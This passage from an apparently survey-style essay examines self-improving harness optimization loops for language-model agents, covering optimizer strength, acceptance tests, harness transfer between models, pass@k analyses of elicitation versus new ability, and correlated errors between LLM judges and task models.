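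What the optimizer could edit probably matters more. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, most edits were to skills, and a task model can ignore a useless skill. Luna was editing code that ran on every task, so one mistake could affect all five benchmarks. Diagnosis was also harder because Luna had to find the causes of failure in 60 records from very different tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash did much better when Xu later gave it a new set of tasks with an obvious problem. It had no way to look at images, so it added one, and its score on tasks with images or video rose by 17.0 points.

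Bad edits did more damage because the loop had no acceptance rule. A loop that compared the old and new versions on enough tasks would probably have rejected Luna's worst changes and kept Luna near its starting score. Stronger models need this protection too. In a later round, Sol added a rule that made one type of task impossible, and its score on that benchmark fell from 47% to 38%.

An earlier experiment also found that a self-editing loop can make performance worse when the model is weak. *Self-Taught Optimizer* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) took a short program that uses a model to improve other programs and ran it on its own code. The program's average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

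So a stronger optimizer seems to matter most when edits can do real damage and go into use untested. This is an inference from experiments that differ in many ways. A direct test would have Sol edit Luna's harness and Luna edit Sol's, under the same acceptance rule.

### One strong optimizer with three task models

Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, used Claude Opus 5.5 as an optimizer to build a separate harness for each of three models. The task was to repair security flaws in software. In each round, the optimizer read failed and successful attempts, then proposed two sets of edits. The system accepted a set only if it raised the success rate on separate tasks and did so again in fresh runs. The table shows success rates in percent before and after.

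| Task model | SEC-bench | CyberGym-E2E | PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.8 → 40.8 | 4.9 → 17.1 | 0.0 → 10.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5 → 77.7 | 40.2 → 70.7 | 5.3 → 18.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5 → 91.8 | 58.7 → 73.9 | 16.0 → 28.3 |

A model's starting strength didn't predict how much it gained. The weakest model, Gemma-4-E4B, gained most on SEC-bench but least on the other two benchmarks. All three models gained about 30 points or more on SEC-bench from a better harness, even GPT-OSS-120B, which started at almost 60%.

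Gemma-4-E4B's improvement contrasts with Qwen3-32B's small gains in Lin and colleagues' experiment, although both models started with success rates below 5% on the main coding benchmark. The harness for Gemma-4-E4B included a tool that rebuilt the software and checked the repair in one step, and its instructions forbade the model to finish until that check passed. More than half of the model's actions used the new tools. This harness may have helped more because it didn't rely on the model to find and load the right advice. The tasks and optimizers also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

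Even with such a strong optimizer, the acceptance test rejected the proposals in 17 of the 22 rounds spent building harnesses for the two Gemma models. In three consecutive rounds for Gemma-4-E4B, five of the proposed sets of edits lowered the success rate by more than 30 points.

### Moving a harness to another model

The harnesses that Lbath and colleagues built for the two Gemma models corrected different weaknesses. In 45% of its original runs, Gemma-4-31B hit a limit before submitting a repair, usually while repeating the same command. Its new harness interrupted these loops and required a written hypothesis before every command. Gemma-4-E4B tended to stop early, after a median of 16 steps, so its harness made it keep testing.

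GPT-OSS-120B kept corrupting files when it edited several lines at once, so the optimizer gave it a safer editing tool. Lbath and colleagues found that each model gained most from its own harness and that a harness built for one model doesn't necessarily help another.

This fits the distinction between knowledge of a task and corrections for a particular model. A prompt that describes the task can help many models, which may be why GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 mini. An instruction that stops one model from repeating itself may only slow down a model that doesn't have that problem. After an upgrade, a developer should therefore compare the old harness with a simple one before building further on the old one.

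Some improvements help weaker models more. Xu cites work on Meta-Harness, a system in which a coding agent rewrites another agent's harness. On a set of command-line tasks, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score more than Claude Opus 4.6's. Opus may already do unaided what the harness helps Haiku do, so its smaller gain doesn't mean that the loop itself works worse with stronger models.

### New abilities or more reliable use of old ones

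A higher score can come from solving new problems or from solving the same ones more often. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated the two by running each harness up to 128 times on every task. Their measure, pass@*k*, estimates the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If a task succeeds *c* times in *n* runs, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

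where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A task that succeeds in one of four runs has a pass@1 of 1/4 and a pass@2 of 1 − 3/6, or 1/2. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. A harness that makes old successes more reliable raises pass@1, while one that solves new problems also raises pass@*k* for large *k*.

With Claude Opus 5 as the optimizer, Meta-Harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25.1 points on LawBench, where the model has to identify criminal charges. The small model with the optimized harness beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness by 16.1 points, but this advantage disappeared with 11 or more attempts per case. With 64 attempts, the small model solved 53 of 100 cases with the original harness and 56 with the optimized one, while the large model solved 60. Most of the gain in pass@1 came from cases that the small model could already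 solve sometimes.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once on LawBench and on the hard tasks from HotpotQA and AppWorld. HotpotQA requires several searches per question, and AppWorld requires an agent to operate simulated apps. The ranges cover two optimization runs.

| Tasks | Attempts | Original harness | Optimized harness | Stronger comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 64 | 53 | 56 | 60 |
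| HotpotQA, hard | 128 | 70.7 | 70.7–73.2 | 78.0 |
| AppWorld, hard | 128 | 82.5 | 88.9–92.1 | 92.1 |

The HotpotQA comparison is between Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B with the original harness. The AppWorld comparison is between GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort and the same model at high effort with the original harness. The HotpotQA percentages correspond to 29 or 30 of 41 questions for the small model and 32 for the large one, so this difference is weak evidence. All 40 harnesses from one of the runs scored below the larger model on hard questions, but they were tested on the same 41 questions with the same task model.

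AppWorld provides better evidence that a harness can make new problems solvable, but the optimized harness also made individual HotpotQA questions solvable. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the relevant page in 128 runs. The optimized harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. A loop can expand what a model can do when the model lacks information or a tool that the harness can supply.

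Giving hard questions more weight during optimization raised pass@1 on hard HotpotQA questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost the same as the larger model, but didn't increase the number solved within 128 attempts. Similarly, when Qi and colleagues trained models on their own verdicts, the success rate on one attempt improved, but the success rate within 32 attempts barely changed.

Greater reliability is still valuable for a product that gets one attempt per request. It matters less for a loop that must learn from its own successes, because the optimizer may never see a solution to the hardest tasks. In these tests, a stronger model or more reasoning helped more on those tasks than harness optimization did.

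The gains in reliability also didn't carry over well to new data. Kim and colleagues tested the harness optimized for three text-classification datasets, including LawBench, on three others. With 64 attempts, it solved 6 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks than the original harness. On a dataset of bank customers' messages, it sometimes gave two labels when only one was allowed. The optimizer had written a rule that chose the prompt based on the number and length of the labels, and here the rule chose a prompt that allows several labels, as legal cases require.

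### Are stronger models better judges?

A stronger judge is often more accurate. In Song and colleagues' experiment, a stronger judge found more of a fixed task model's mistakes. In Landesberg's comparison, GPT-5.2 was much better than Llama-3.3-70B at choosing among answers to the same prompt.

However, a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it will do a particular judging task. When Huang, Qiu and Sala compared judges on five datasets, GPT-4.1 matched the labels more often than GPT-5 did, although GPT-4 had written some of those labels. Stronger judges also didn't clearly help in Kim's table-recognition experiment. Qi and colleagues report that even Gemma 3 27B struggled to check solutions to the logic puzzles.

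The judge's accuracy also depends on which model's mistakes it has to find. If both models improve, the task model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to catch and may be ones the judge would also make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

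This limits how much a panel of strong judges can help. Zhou's panel of three model families, for example, still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Asking the same model to judge in several ways can catch some more errors. For Qwen-2 72B, Song and colleagues found gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when each of three judging methods was used alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. But the gains from different methods tended to be more closely correlated in larger models.

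A made-up example with yes-or-no questions shows how shared errors can shrink the loop's contribution. A weak task model and a weak judge each get 30% of questions wrong, independently of each other. The judge therefore misses 30% of the task model's mistakes, so 9% of all answers are wrong but accepted. After the developer upgrades both models, each gets only 10% of questions wrong, but the judge shares 60% of the task model's mistakes, so 6% of all answers are wrong but accepted. The upgraded system accepts fewer wrong answers, but its judge catches only 40% of mistakes instead of 70%. If the loop can fix every mistake the judge catches, it adds 21 percentage points of accuracy with the weak models and 4 with the strong ones.
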